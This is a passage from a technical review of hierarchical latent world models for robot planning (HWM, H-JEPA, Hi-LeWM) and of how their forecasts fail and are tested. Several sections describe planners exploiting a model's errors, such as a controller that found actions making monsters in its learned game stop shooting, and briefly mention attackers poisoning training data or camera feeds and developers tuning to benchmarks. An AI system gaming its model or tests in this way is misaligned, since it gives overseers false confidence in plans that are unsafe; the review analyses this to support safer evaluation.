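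The researchers also tested policies that map images directly to movements. The policy π0.5, which received written instructions instead of a goal image, succeeded in 68 percent of trials with the cup and 36 percent with the box. Another policy, Octo, succeeded in 43 percent of trials with the drawers, but the robot destroyed the drawer during the trials. In a success rate, that accident would count as one failed attempt, the same as leaving a drawer half open.

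In simulation, HWM helped more when the goal was farther away. The table shows success rates in percent. The flat planner was DINO-WM on Push-T and PLDM in the mazes, whose layouts were not in the training data.

| Task | Distance to goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100 | 100 |
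| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84 | 95 |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44 | 83 |

HWM's larger parameter count does not explain its gain over the flat planners. On the longest Push-T tasks, a flat model with 98 million parameters reached 15 percent, compared with 61 percent for an HWM with 94 million. The maze result is less certain because the same size comparison gives the small flat planner 63 percent on the longest routes instead of 44, which would halve HWM's advantage.

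On the robot recordings, the lower predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper one was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. The lower predictor needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper one needed only one. A slower level reduces compounding error when it covers the same period in fewer steps.

The size of the macro-action also matters, and four numbers worked best. With fewer, the upper planner often failed to find a valid route for the robot arm. With many more, it produced subgoals that the lower planner could not reach by simple movements.

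### A separate latent space for each level

Because HWM's two levels share a latent space, its upper level has to predict every detail that the lower level needs. For a walking robot, that includes the angle of each leg several seconds ahead. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in H-JEPA by giving each level its own encoder and latent space.

The first level encodes the image. Each level $\ell$ above it takes every $s_\ell$-th state of the level below and encodes it again, and it combines the actions in between into a macro-action:

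$$z^{(\ell)}_t = E^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}_{s_\ell t}\big), \qquad a^{(\ell)}_t = A^{(\ell)}\big(a^{(\ell-1)}_{s_\ell t}, \dots, a^{(\ell-1)}_{s_\ell (t+1)-1}\big)$$

In the simulated tests, a step of the first level covers five steps of the environment and every stride is 2, so the levels cover 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Each level has a prediction loss and a SIGReg term. In a simplified form that leaves out the earlier states the predictor also receives in training, the loss is

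$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \big\lVert F^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell)}_t, a^{(\ell)}_t\big) - z^{(\ell)}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{SIGReg}\big(Z^{(\ell)}\big)$$

All levels train together, so errors at the top level also adjust the encoders below it. H-JEPA with a single level is the same as LeWM.

Planning again runs from the top down. The top level searches for macro-actions that bring its final predicted state close to the goal, which it has encoded in its own latent space. It then passes its first predicted state, $\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_1$, to the level below. That level cannot compare this subgoal directly with its own states, so it first encodes its prediction into the space above:

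$$a^{(\ell),*} = \arg\min_{a^{(\ell)}} \Big\lVert E^{(\ell+1)}\big(\hat z^{(\ell)}_{s_{\ell+1}}\big) - \hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_1 \Big\rVert^2$$

If the upper space records where a walking robot is but not how its legs are bent, any leg position that gets the robot to the right place satisfies the subgoal. The lower level can then choose whichever position is easiest to reach.

(The name H-JEPA has another use. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *GeoWorld*, apply it to a "hyperbolic" JEPA, which maps the latent states of V-JEPA 2 into a curved space where distances can represent a hierarchy. It has no slower level, and it improved success by about 2 to 3 percent in planning the steps of everyday tasks from video.)

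Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on 50 tasks in each of four simulated environments, with three training runs for each model. In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a place shown in an image. In the second environment, a dot moves through four rooms while another dot wanders independently. In the third, a robot arm picks up a cube. The table gives average success rates in percent.

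| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18 | 39 | 73 | 63 |
| Four rooms | 41 | 81 | 96 | 80 |
| Cube | 32 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 40 | 45 | 17 | 1 |

A third level helped in three of the environments, and the three-level model needed less computation at planning time than the flat model. The drop from 73 to 63 percent in the maze could be due to chance, since the four-level model's results varied widely between runs.

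The failure on Push-T probably comes from a shortage of training data. Training four levels requires recordings of at least 121 consecutive steps, but an average Push-T episode lasts only 125, so the four-level model had 14 percent as many training examples as the flat one. Extra levels need long recordings, which may be hardest to get for accidents and other events that cut an episode short.

The best kind of recording also differed between levels. In the ant maze, a two-level model trained on a mixture of aimless and purposeful walking had a 54 percent success rate. When Zhang and colleagues trained the lower level only on aimless walking and the upper level only on purposeful walking, the rate rose to 67 percent. The opposite assignment gave 2 percent. Apparently the lower level needs training data with many kinds of movement, and the upper level needs data with purposeful routes.

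### Why the extra spaces help

H-JEPA divides a long task into shorter ones and measures the distance to the goal in a more abstract space. To isolate the effect of that space, Zhang and colleagues used just the first level's predictor to plan, in one long search without subgoals. They varied only the latent space in which they compared the predicted final state with the goal.

In the four rooms, the three-level model succeeded 43 percent of the time with distances measured in its first latent space and 71 percent with distances measured in its third. The better distance measure therefore added 28 percentage points without any upper-level planning. With the full hierarchy, the model succeeded 96 percent of the time.

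Maps of these distances in the ant maze suggest why. In the first latent space, all places except those near the goal appeared almost equally far from it, so the distances gave a planner little guidance until the robot was close. In the higher spaces, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

Yet in the ant maze, the change of space helped little by itself. With the best of the higher spaces, the three-level model succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the full hierarchy. HWM, which has slower levels but a single space, reached a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate when Zhang and colleagues gave it the same data and three levels. Most of the gain in this maze therefore required both the change of space and the slower levels.

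On the cube task, measuring distance in a higher space could lower the success rate, which fell in the three-level model from 25 percent with the first space to 14 percent with the third. HWM also performed about as well as H-JEPA in the four rooms and on Push-T, so separate spaces do not always help much. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) describes a planner that also uses two latent spaces but switches back to measuring distance in the lower one for the final approach to the goal, where fine detail is most likely to matter.

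### What the upper levels discard

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on each level to see what its latent states contained. The ant's position remained easy to read at every level, but its body pose became harder to read at higher levels. In the four rooms, the position of the dot that the agent controls remained readable at higher levels, while that of the wandering dot became harder to read.

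The wandering dot moves smoothly most of the time but jumps to a random place about every 35 steps. First-level predictions cover only five steps, so they usually contain no jump. Fourth-level predictions cover 40 steps, so most contain at least one, and the dot's final position is close to random. Encoding this position increases the prediction loss, so training pushes the upper encoders to drop it.

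LeCun argues that this will happen, but the training loss measures only predictability, not importance. An upper level could stop representing a child running about near a road for the same reason it stops representing the wandering dot.

Whether the second level selectively loses fast detail depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly each part of a scene changes. In the ant maze, the four rooms and a simulated humanoid, the fastest part changed between 3.1 and 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest, and the second level lost fast detail. In Push-T, the cube task and a large collection of real robot recordings called DROID, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the second level kept nearly everything. When a robot pushes a block, the arm and the block move at similar speeds, so there is no fast detail to separate out.

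Six environments are too few to establish a rule, and speed is only a rough guide to predictability. A spinning fan, for example, moves fast but is easy to predict. An engineer who adds an upper level has to probe it to find out whether it is abstract and which details it has dropped.

### When the model keeps the background and loses the robot

The DROID recordings also exposed a more serious failure. They show people operating robot arms by remote control, with a different scene, lighting and set of objects in each episode. When Zhang and colleagues trained a JEPA on them with only the prediction loss and SIGReg, its latent states kept information about the scene but lost information about the robot. They call this slow-feature collapse.

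An encoder can satisfy both the prediction loss and SIGReg while discarding everything that changes within an episode. Suppose it assigns each scene a random point from an isotropic Gaussian and maps every frame of an episode to its scene's point. The state then never changes within an episode, so the predictor can copy its input and make no error. Across the whole collection, the points follow a Gaussian distribution, which satisfies SIGReg. Zhang and colleagues prove that no penalty on the overall distribution of states can rule this out, because such a penalty does not depend on the order in which the states occur.

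Simulated tests can hide the problem when the background is identical in every episode. An encoder that records only the background then gives the same state for every frame, which SIGReg penalises heavily. Differences between episodes accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the latent states in the cube task and 75 percent in DROID.

The remedy was to make the latent states reveal what the robot did. An inverse-dynamics loss trains a small network $I$ to work out the action from two consecutive states:

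$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{idm}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{1}{d_a}\,\big\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action. If the two states are identical and show only the background, they say nothing about how the arm moved. With actions scaled to a variance of 1, and no way to guess them from the scene, the loss then cannot fall below 1. Multiplied by a weight of 50, it makes slow-feature collapse very costly.

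DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues compared each planned path of the robot's hand with the path the human operator had taken. On their scale, 100 percent is an exact match and 0 percent is the score of an arm that never moves. In one set of single-level models, a run without the inverse-dynamics loss ended at −81 percent, while runs with it averaged 31 percent. Adding a second level improved the plans further with less computation.

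This is weak evidence about real robots because the test used only 16 recordings and no robot carried out the plans. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same measure in the simulated cube task, every plan below a certain score failed, but so did most plans above it.

The loss also requires a record of the actions, which most video lacks. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding change in the latent states over time. This stopped the predictor from ignoring the actions, but the resulting plans worked no better than leaving the arm still.

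Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, found a weakness in the usual form of the loss. If the network receives both states in full, the encoder can satisfy the loss by adding a hint about the action to the second state, without representing the movement properly. Delta-JEPA gives the network only the difference between the two states and drops SIGReg. It succeeded 100 percent of the time on the two-room task, compared with 75 percent for LeWM, and 79 percent of the time on the cube task, compared with 64 percent. Both tasks are simulated, so the results don't show whether the method would prevent slow-feature collapse on video as varied as DROID.

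An inverse-dynamics loss trains a model to keep information only about what the actions affect. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Sobal and colleagues in which a model trained this way kept the position of a dot that the actions controlled, with a probe error of 0.035. The error for a stationary dot was 0.272, worse than the 0.235 expected from guessing. A robot arm's model could lose the position of an obstacle on the table in the same way.

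### Adding an upper level to a finished model

Hierarchy improved results in HWM and H-JEPA, but not dependably in *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026), which added an upper level to an already trained LeWM. The resulting model, Hi-LeWM, keeps the trained encoder and lower predictor unchanged and follows HWM's method of planning with macro-actions and subgoals. The table shows each planner's success rate on Push-T, in percent, at its best settings.

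| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Hi-LeWM, free search, replanning | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search, replanning | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search, one plan | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

With a free search, the hierarchy performed worse than the flat planner at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals with real intermediate states from the recordings. The success rate at 50 steps rose to 73.3 percent. The lower level could therefore follow good subgoals, and the hierarchy had performed poorly because the upper level supplied bad ones.

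The upper predictor was not the main problem either. With macro-actions from real recordings, its error was 0.081 for the first predicted state and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions the planner chose, the first error rose to 0.347 and the second fell to 0.011. The search had found macro-actions that seemed to reach the goal almost exactly, but through an intermediate state that was badly wrong. The predictor was trained only on macro-actions that represented real movements, while the planner could try any 32 numbers, including combinations that represented no real movement. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited its learned simulation of a game in a similar way.

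Caselli and colleagues therefore made the planner search only near macro-actions computed from the training recordings. At 75 steps, this raised the success rate from 15.3 to 32.7 percent. At 50 steps, the hierarchy beat the flat planner only when it also made one upper-level plan at the start and followed that plan's subgoals in order. At 75 steps, following one plan worked worse than replanning because it left early errors in the plan uncorrected.

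Part of the improvement over flat LeWM may come from extra computation. The flat planner tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, while at 50 steps the upper level of Hi-LeWM alone tried 1,500 in each of 40 rounds. The need for a constraint varied with the task. In the cube-moving task, Hi-LeWM reached 66.7 percent at the longest distance with an unconstrained search, compared with 53.3 percent for the flat planner.

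HWM and H-JEPA already include a constraint of this kind. Both store about 4,000 recent macro-actions from training and keep each number in a new macro-action within the middle 96 percent of the stored values. Their macro-actions are also shorter, with four numbers in H-JEPA and in HWM's robot trials. Limiting each number separately still allows unusual combinations, but far fewer with four numbers than with 32. Caselli and colleagues add that HWM's stronger results on Push-T come from a larger model, so their own results should not count against hierarchy in general.

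They also used a decoder to turn the subgoals into images. The free search produced blurred images with the block in places it could not have reached, while the constrained search produced sharper ones, closer to positions the agent could bring about. This difference would not have shown up in the planner's score, because the score measured only how close the final predicted state was to the goal.

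## How predictions fail and how they are tested

Hi-LeWM's search failed because it could choose macro-actions unlike any in the training data. Missing data is one of four common sources of dangerous forecasts. The others are hazards lost from the latent state, unjustified confidence, and planners whose search favours the model's mistakes. An attacker can also cause any of these failures, for example by tampering with the training data or the camera feed.

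### Missing data, forgotten objects and false confidence

Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain many images of a scene but few records of what a particular action does there. For example, a warehouse robot may film a glass shelf every day without hitting it. When its planner evaluates a path that brushes the shelf, the model has to extrapolate. More recording may not fill the gap because, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the most important failures "may never appear in a static training corpus".

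The usual test hides this problem because engineers often pick the test data at random from the same recordings as the training data, and both lack the same events. Error jumps when the test includes new buildings, objects or actions, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such tests separately.

A model with good data can still lose track of a hazard. Its latent state may omit a child who has walked behind a van, or still place a box where it was before someone moved it. The forecast may then be wrong because it starts from the wrong state, even if the model correctly predicts how a scene changes. The typical sign of this failure is a forecast that is accurate while an object is in view and wrong soon after it disappears.

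*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a controlled test of this. The test uses 900 generated sequences, divided equally among free motion, collisions and objects passing out of sight. Each model receives eight time steps and predicts the next eight. In one version, the input for a hidden object contains only its last visible position and a marker that it is out of view, because a model that received the true position would not need memory. A harder set keeps objects out of sight for longer. The models receive object positions instead of images, so the test separates memory from vision. It does not show how a robot would behave, because the models take no actions.

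An overconfident model predicts ranges that are too narrow. For example, ranges that should contain a pedestrian's position 95 percent of the time might contain it only 70 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from a planner's failure to act on a correct warning. Both can lead to the same accident, but fixing the first requires a better model and fixing the second requires a better planner.

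### How planners exploit a model's errors

A planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose a robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from a person, but every plan it considers would actually bring it within 0.4 metres. Its model predicts the clearance for each plan, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Each plan then has a 16 percent chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one plan appears to meet it is 82 percent with ten plans, and with a hundred it is almost certain. If the robot chooses the plan with the largest predicted clearance out of a hundred, that prediction will average about 0.65 metres, which is 0.25 metres too high even though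 the model is unbiased across all plans.

In practice, similar plans tend to share errors, so the errors are not independent. This reduces the number of separate chances to be wrong, but a whole group of plans can look safe because of the same error. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found such a group of plans, which made the monsters in its learned version of a game stop shooting.

When a planner exploits errors in its model, predicted and actual results differ more for the plans it chooses than for plans drawn at random. Engineers who measure error only on recorded behaviour will miss this difference. Penalising uncertain forecasts can help if the model's uncertainty rises where its errors do, but some studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues found uncertainty estimates too unreliable for this.

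### Why average error misleads

Consider three plans for driving past an obstacle, with a minimum permitted clearance of 0.5 metres. The table gives clearances in metres.

| Plan | True clearance | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean error | | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Model A has half the average error of Model B, but it classifies the unsafe third plan as safe. That error is decision-critical, because it changes which plans count as safe. Model B underestimates every clearance by 0.2 metres, but with this limit it still sorts the plans correctly into safe and unsafe, so none of its errors is decision-critical.

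Whether Model A causes an accident depends on the planner. A planner that maximises clearance would choose the first plan with either model. One that takes the fastest permitted route would choose the third if it were a shortcut. Model B's caution can also rule out safe plans, as it would the second if the limit were 0.75 metres.

The formal test that Wang and colleagues propose also counts a change in the predicted safety margin, so it would return 1 for both models. An engineer could not tell from that result alone whether the model had left out a danger or exaggerated one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise reporting which relation changed, along with the planner, the planning horizon and the actual outcome.

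### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues sort tests of safety into four levels, according to how far each follows a forecast towards its consequences.

| Level | What the test examines | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicted states and their stated uncertainty | That the remaining errors leave decisions unchanged |
| Planning | Which plans the planner permits and selects | That the machine will carry out the plan as intended |
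| Behaviour | What happens when the machine acts | That rare events and untested conditions are safe |
| Operation | Alarms, interventions, recovery and updates over time | That new conditions or later versions will be as safe |

Few benchmarks connect these levels. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, other embodied agents and world models. Of these, 113 score the success of an agent acting in its environment, and 43 score predictions without acting on them. Only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

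### Scoring pictures and physics

The most common tests at the model level score generated video. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on videos of a simulated two-armed robot, using 16 measures that range from sharpness to the path of the arm. A sharp video can still show the arm in the wrong place. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, scored 0.68 for image quality but 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. CtrlWorld, which was built for robots, scored 0.35 and 0.48 on the same measures. The comparison somewhat favours CtrlWorld, because it receives the robot's actions, while Wan 2.6 receives a written instruction that leaves the exact path open.

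Physics-IQ compares generated video with real experiments, such as a falling row of dominoes. *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 198 eight-second scenarios, which cover 66 events from three camera angles. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame from just before the main event, and generates the rest. Three metrics compare where and when things move, and a fourth measures the squared difference between the generated and real videos. The researchers filmed every event twice, and a score of 100 percent means the generated motion matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

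This scoring allows for some of the natural variation in real events. However, *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) notes that developers report Physics-IQ scores for new models and that some methods optimise for the benchmark directly. Its revised benchmark improves the prompts and removes motion caused by flaws in the footage, but developers could still tune models to these 198 scenarios.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures, without reference videos, whether generated videos obey physical relationships. Its 40 tasks cover mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. In October, the best of eight video generators scored 57.76 out of 100, and results varied widely between tasks. This average has the same weakness as the mean error in the clearance example, because a model could do well on optics and badly on collisions.

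### Measuring surprise

Models that do not generate video need a different test. Developmental psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball that stops at a wall and one that passes through it. Researchers show a world model similar pairs of videos and count a pair as correct if the model's prediction error, or surprise, is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 percent.

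Models do poorly on the harder versions. The predictive models tested in *IntPhys 2* (2025) scored near chance overall. Some exceeded 65 percent on object permanence and continuous motion, but those subsets were small. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA, an earlier version of V-JEPA 2, scored 50.7 percent on the 2,048 pairs of another benchmark, GRASP. A version that also learned from physical measurements over time scored 57.8 percent. Further training on video alone reached about 55.6 percent, so the measurements accounted for less than a third of the gain.

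A harmless change can also cause a high surprise score. Maes and colleagues found that LeWM's surprise score rose when an object suddenly jumped to a new place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared the scores for jumps and colour changes, using 100 matched events per task. In the two-room task, LeWM's score was only 1.3 times as high for the jump as for the colour change. A monitor based on LeWM's score might therefore stop a robot whenever the lighting changed. Fork-JEPA, a model trained to compare the results of two actions from the same state, had a ratio of 7.5. Its advantage over LeWM was smaller in the tasks of pushing a block (3.4 against 2.5) and moving a cube (3.0 against 1.9).

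*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises the related objection that a model can have a higher total error for the impossible video even if the extra error occurs in a different place or at a different time from the violation. Checking where and when the error occurs would help rule this out. Even then, the test would only show that the model detected an impossible event after it appeared, not that it could predict a possible accident in advance, as a planner needs to.

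Physion is closer to that need because it tests predictions of whether one object will touch another. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2 percent and people scored 74.2 percent, but they tended to be wrong about different scenes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.91, and models agreed with people at only 0.48. A supervisor therefore could not reliably tell which of the model's forecasts need checking from how hard the scenes seem.

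V-JEPA 2's two results are hard to compare because the tests measure different things. A test can use a probe trained on the model's latent states, or it can use the model's own prediction error. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) distinguishes between these methods. On IntPhys 2, probes trained on V-JEPA 2's latent states separated possible from impossible events with about 58 percent accuracy. This shows that the states contain some relevant information, but not that the model uses it to make predictions.

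### Action-following and calibration

A planner also needs forecasts that change correctly when the action changes. Shang and colleagues measure action-following by giving a model three different instructions for the same first frame and scoring how much the resulting videos differ. Videos that differ in the wrong way also raise this score. The text-driven version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had the highest action-following score, 0.142, but one of the lowest scores for the arm's path. CogVideoX had the lowest action-following score, 0.008, and the third-highest score for the path.

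Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter test. An engineer runs two actions from the same starting state in both the world model and a trusted simulator, then checks whether the predicted difference between their outcomes matches the simulated one. Jena and colleagues found that existing benchmarks almost never test predictions about alternative actions.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives many actions a 2 percent chance of causing a collision, about 2 percent of them should cause one. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

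A model can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the situations that matter. Suppose it forecasts a 2 percent risk of collision for each of 1,000 manoeuvres. On dry roads, 5 of 950 end in a collision, and on ice, 15 of 50 do. The total is 20, as forecast, but the true risk on ice is 30 percent. A model that gave the right probability for each surface would improve the Brier score only from 0.0196 to 0.0155. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately for each hazard, level of severity and distance into the future.

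A planner selects the plans with the lowest predicted risk, which include many whose risk the model has underestimated. Calibration therefore has to be measured on the selected plans too, even if the model is well calibrated across all the plans considered. None of the 16 video measures in WorldArena covers calibration, so a high score on them is no reason to trust a model's probabilities.

### Testing the planner's choices

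At the planning level, Wang and colleagues propose a paired-candidate test. An engineer takes a fixed set of plans and evaluates each one in the world model and in an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the model selects, $\tau^*$ is the best feasible plan and $U_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the value of a plan in the trusted reference, the cost of the wrong choice is

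$$U_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

The engineer also counts the unsafe plans that the model accepts and the safe plans that it rejects. In the clearance example, Model A accepts one unsafe plan, and Model B makes neither kind of error. The test depends on a good set of candidate plans, because a model that judges every plan correctly is still no help if all of them are dangerous. Wang and colleagues recommend the test, but the research they review has no established version of it.

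Some researchers test whether world models can be used to compare robot policies without running them on a robot. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of the robot policy π0.5 on different amounts of data. They ran each version inside two world models and an ordinary simulator, then compared the success rates. The rates in CtrlWorld correlated strongly with those in the simulator, while the rates in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less well. Both world models consistently gave higher success rates than the simulator. Shang and colleagues suggest that the world models had partly overfitted to successful recordings. The separate AI model that judged success from the generated videos may also have contributed to the error.

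*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that consistent rankings and reliable decisions are more informative than pixel accuracy. But a correct ranking is not enough for safety, because a company deciding whether a robot is safe enough to deploy needs to know its actual success rate. Model A ranks all three plans correctly, and CtrlWorld could identify the best of several policies while overestimating how often it succeeds.

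### Testing what happens when the agent acts

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether world models help agents complete tasks. An agent proposes several plans, the world model generates the expected view for each, and another component scores the results. The agent then acts and replans, much as in model predictive control. The table compares agents using the same vision-language model with and without a world model. The figures are success rates in percent, except for question answering, which is scored out of 100.

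| Task | Size of test | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 551 episodes | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Finding the place shown in an image | 144 episodes | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Exploring to answer a question | 184 questions | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 200 episodes | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The gain on the robot arm is four episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance, especially because the last column shows the best of several models. The five models without extra training on robot data did not improve the result. Predicting what happens when a gripper touches something matters more for physical harm than predicting a new view of a room, but it is apparently harder. World models did raise a weaker policy's success rate with the arm from 24.0 to 44.7 percent.

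Training on recordings that included actions improved results more reliably than improving image quality did. In an object-recognition task, this training raised the success rate with the video generator Wan2.1 from 58.3 to 62.6 percent. With another model, increasing the number of simulated futures from about 3 to 11 per episode raised the rate from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. These searches were small, so the result does not show that a planner could compare thousands of futures without choosing plans that look good only because of the model's errors.

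Shang and colleagues used six world models as planners for a simulated robot. Without a world model, π0.5 succeeded 77 percent of the time on one task and 66 percent on another. The best results with a world model were 20 percent on the first task and 35 percent on the second, from different models.

### Does better video mean better decisions?

Shang and colleagues also combined their 16 video measures into one score. The score's correlation was 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on generated data, and 0.360 with success in planning. This suggests that people and automatic measures agree on which videos look good, but that neither is a good predictor of which model will plan well.

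The two lower correlations are much less certain than they look because Shang and colleagues tested only six models in each of those roles. With six models, a measured correlation of 0.360 is compatible with a true value from about −0.64 to 0.91, and a measured correlation of 0.600 with one from about −0.41 to 0.95. These results are too uncertain to show whether visual quality is a good or poor predictor of success.

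A world model can score higher on prediction and still do worse at a task. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added predictions of touch, scored as images of the deformed sensor surface. Genie Envisioner scored 0.456 on structural similarity and Vidar scored 0.278, where higher is better. Yet Genie Envisioner never inserted an HDMI plug, while Vidar succeeded 70 percent of the time. Neither they nor a third model could lift a bottle, which a policy without a world model did in 80 percent of attempts.

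A further experiment by Jin and colleagues shows why success is hard to attribute to the world model alone. When they gave the component that chooses actions the true future images, it succeeded in 66 percent of attempts to adjust a bottle, compared with 32 percent with no future images and 33 percent with shuffled ones. Accurate forecasts therefore helped, but about a third of attempts failed for other reasons even when the forecasts were perfect.

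*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also questions whether a better video score makes a model a better simulator. It describes a more direct test, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts actions from a generated video and checks whether a robot can carry them out. This test would expose a video in which a cup rises smoothly even though the gripper never closed on it.

### From simulation to real machines

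Success in simulation also doesn't reliably predict success on a real robot. Jin and colleagues used six world models as planners in both settings. TesserAct had the best result on one set of simulated tasks, 38 percent, but with a real robot it never poured water successfully and wiped a table in only 30 percent of attempts. CogVideoX succeeded in 2 percent of the same simulated tasks but wiped the real table in half of its attempts. The tasks differed between settings, and each real result comes from only 10 to 20 attempts, so these figures can show a large gap but can't reliably rank the models.

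Policies trained inside world models transferred a little better. On a simulated bell-pressing task, training inside the best world model raised the success rate from 43.8 to 75.0 percent, while training in the simulator itself raised it to 87.3 percent. These are the highest rates reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. On a bottle-lifting task with a real robot, average progress through the stages of the task rose from 10 percent to 25 percent after training in one world model and to 30 percent after training in another.

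All these benchmarks measure task success, not safety. A robot can deliver a cup after nearly hitting someone, and one that stops whenever it is uncertain will avoid collisions but do no work. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting collisions, near misses, interventions and completed tasks separately. Some benchmarks do count harm. SafeBench, for instance, stages dangerous driving situations and records collisions. But a collision count alone does not show whether the forecast, the planner or the brakes were at fault.

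Showing that accidents are rare takes many trials. If a robot completes 100 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could be as high as 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a collision, under conditions like those of real use.

### Testing a system in operation

At the operational level, the test is whether a system detects problems and recovers from them, repeatedly and after changes. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Domberg and Schildbach, who compared a world model's predictions with what then happened. The differences revealed changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. They did not identify the cause, which might be a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or an error in the model. The experiment tested detection but not recovery.

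An accurate alarm can still come too late. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 0.5 metres away and needs 0.2 metres to stop. A detector that raises the alarm after 0.2 seconds leaves enough room, but one that takes 0.4 seconds does not, even if both catch the same share of faults. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend timing the alarm, the intervention and the recovery separately, and comparing them with the last moment when a response could still work.

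Updates can invalidate earlier test results. A new encoder may make the planner's probabilities overconfident or change which plans appear feasible, even if the planner's code is unchanged. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each new version on a fixed set of old hazards as well as newly discovered ones, and checking that engineers can restore the previous version in time. They found little research that follows a system through repeated updates, and no single benchmark that covers all of the internal state, the ranking of plans, physical harm, timely intervention and the return to an earlier version.

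## Reading what the internal state contains

A failed test shows that a forecast was wrong, but often not why. If a robot drives into a box, its latent state may have been missing the box, or the state may have contained the box's position but the predictor didn't use it. The first fault requires a better encoder and the second a better predictor. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the latent state.

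Researchers have four main methods for reading a model's internal state, listed roughly in order of the strength of the evidence: decoding the state into a picture, training a probe on it, splitting it into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, and changing it to see whether the forecast changes as expected.

### Decoding the state into a picture

According to Oh, a decoder can be used for interpretation as well as learning. If the decoded pictures show boxes in exactly the places where there were boxes, the state must contain information about them, because the decoder has no other source for it.

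A single picture is much weaker evidence, and how it misleads depends on the type of decoder. Suppose a child is standing at the kerb in one in twenty of the scenes that produce a given state. The child's jacket has a brightness of 1 and the road behind it 0.4. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will output the average, 0.43, which looks like an empty road. A decoder that generates sharp samples, as diffusion models do, would draw either an empty road or a complete child with made-up details.

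One way to check a decoded picture is to encode pairs of scenes that differ only in whether an obstacle is present. If the decoder draws an obstacle for both, it is adding one based on patterns learned in training. Decoded pictures also cannot show invisible properties, such as an object's weight.

### Training a probe

A probe can look for invisible quantities too, as long as the engineer has the correct values to train it on. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. The usual score on new data is

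$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

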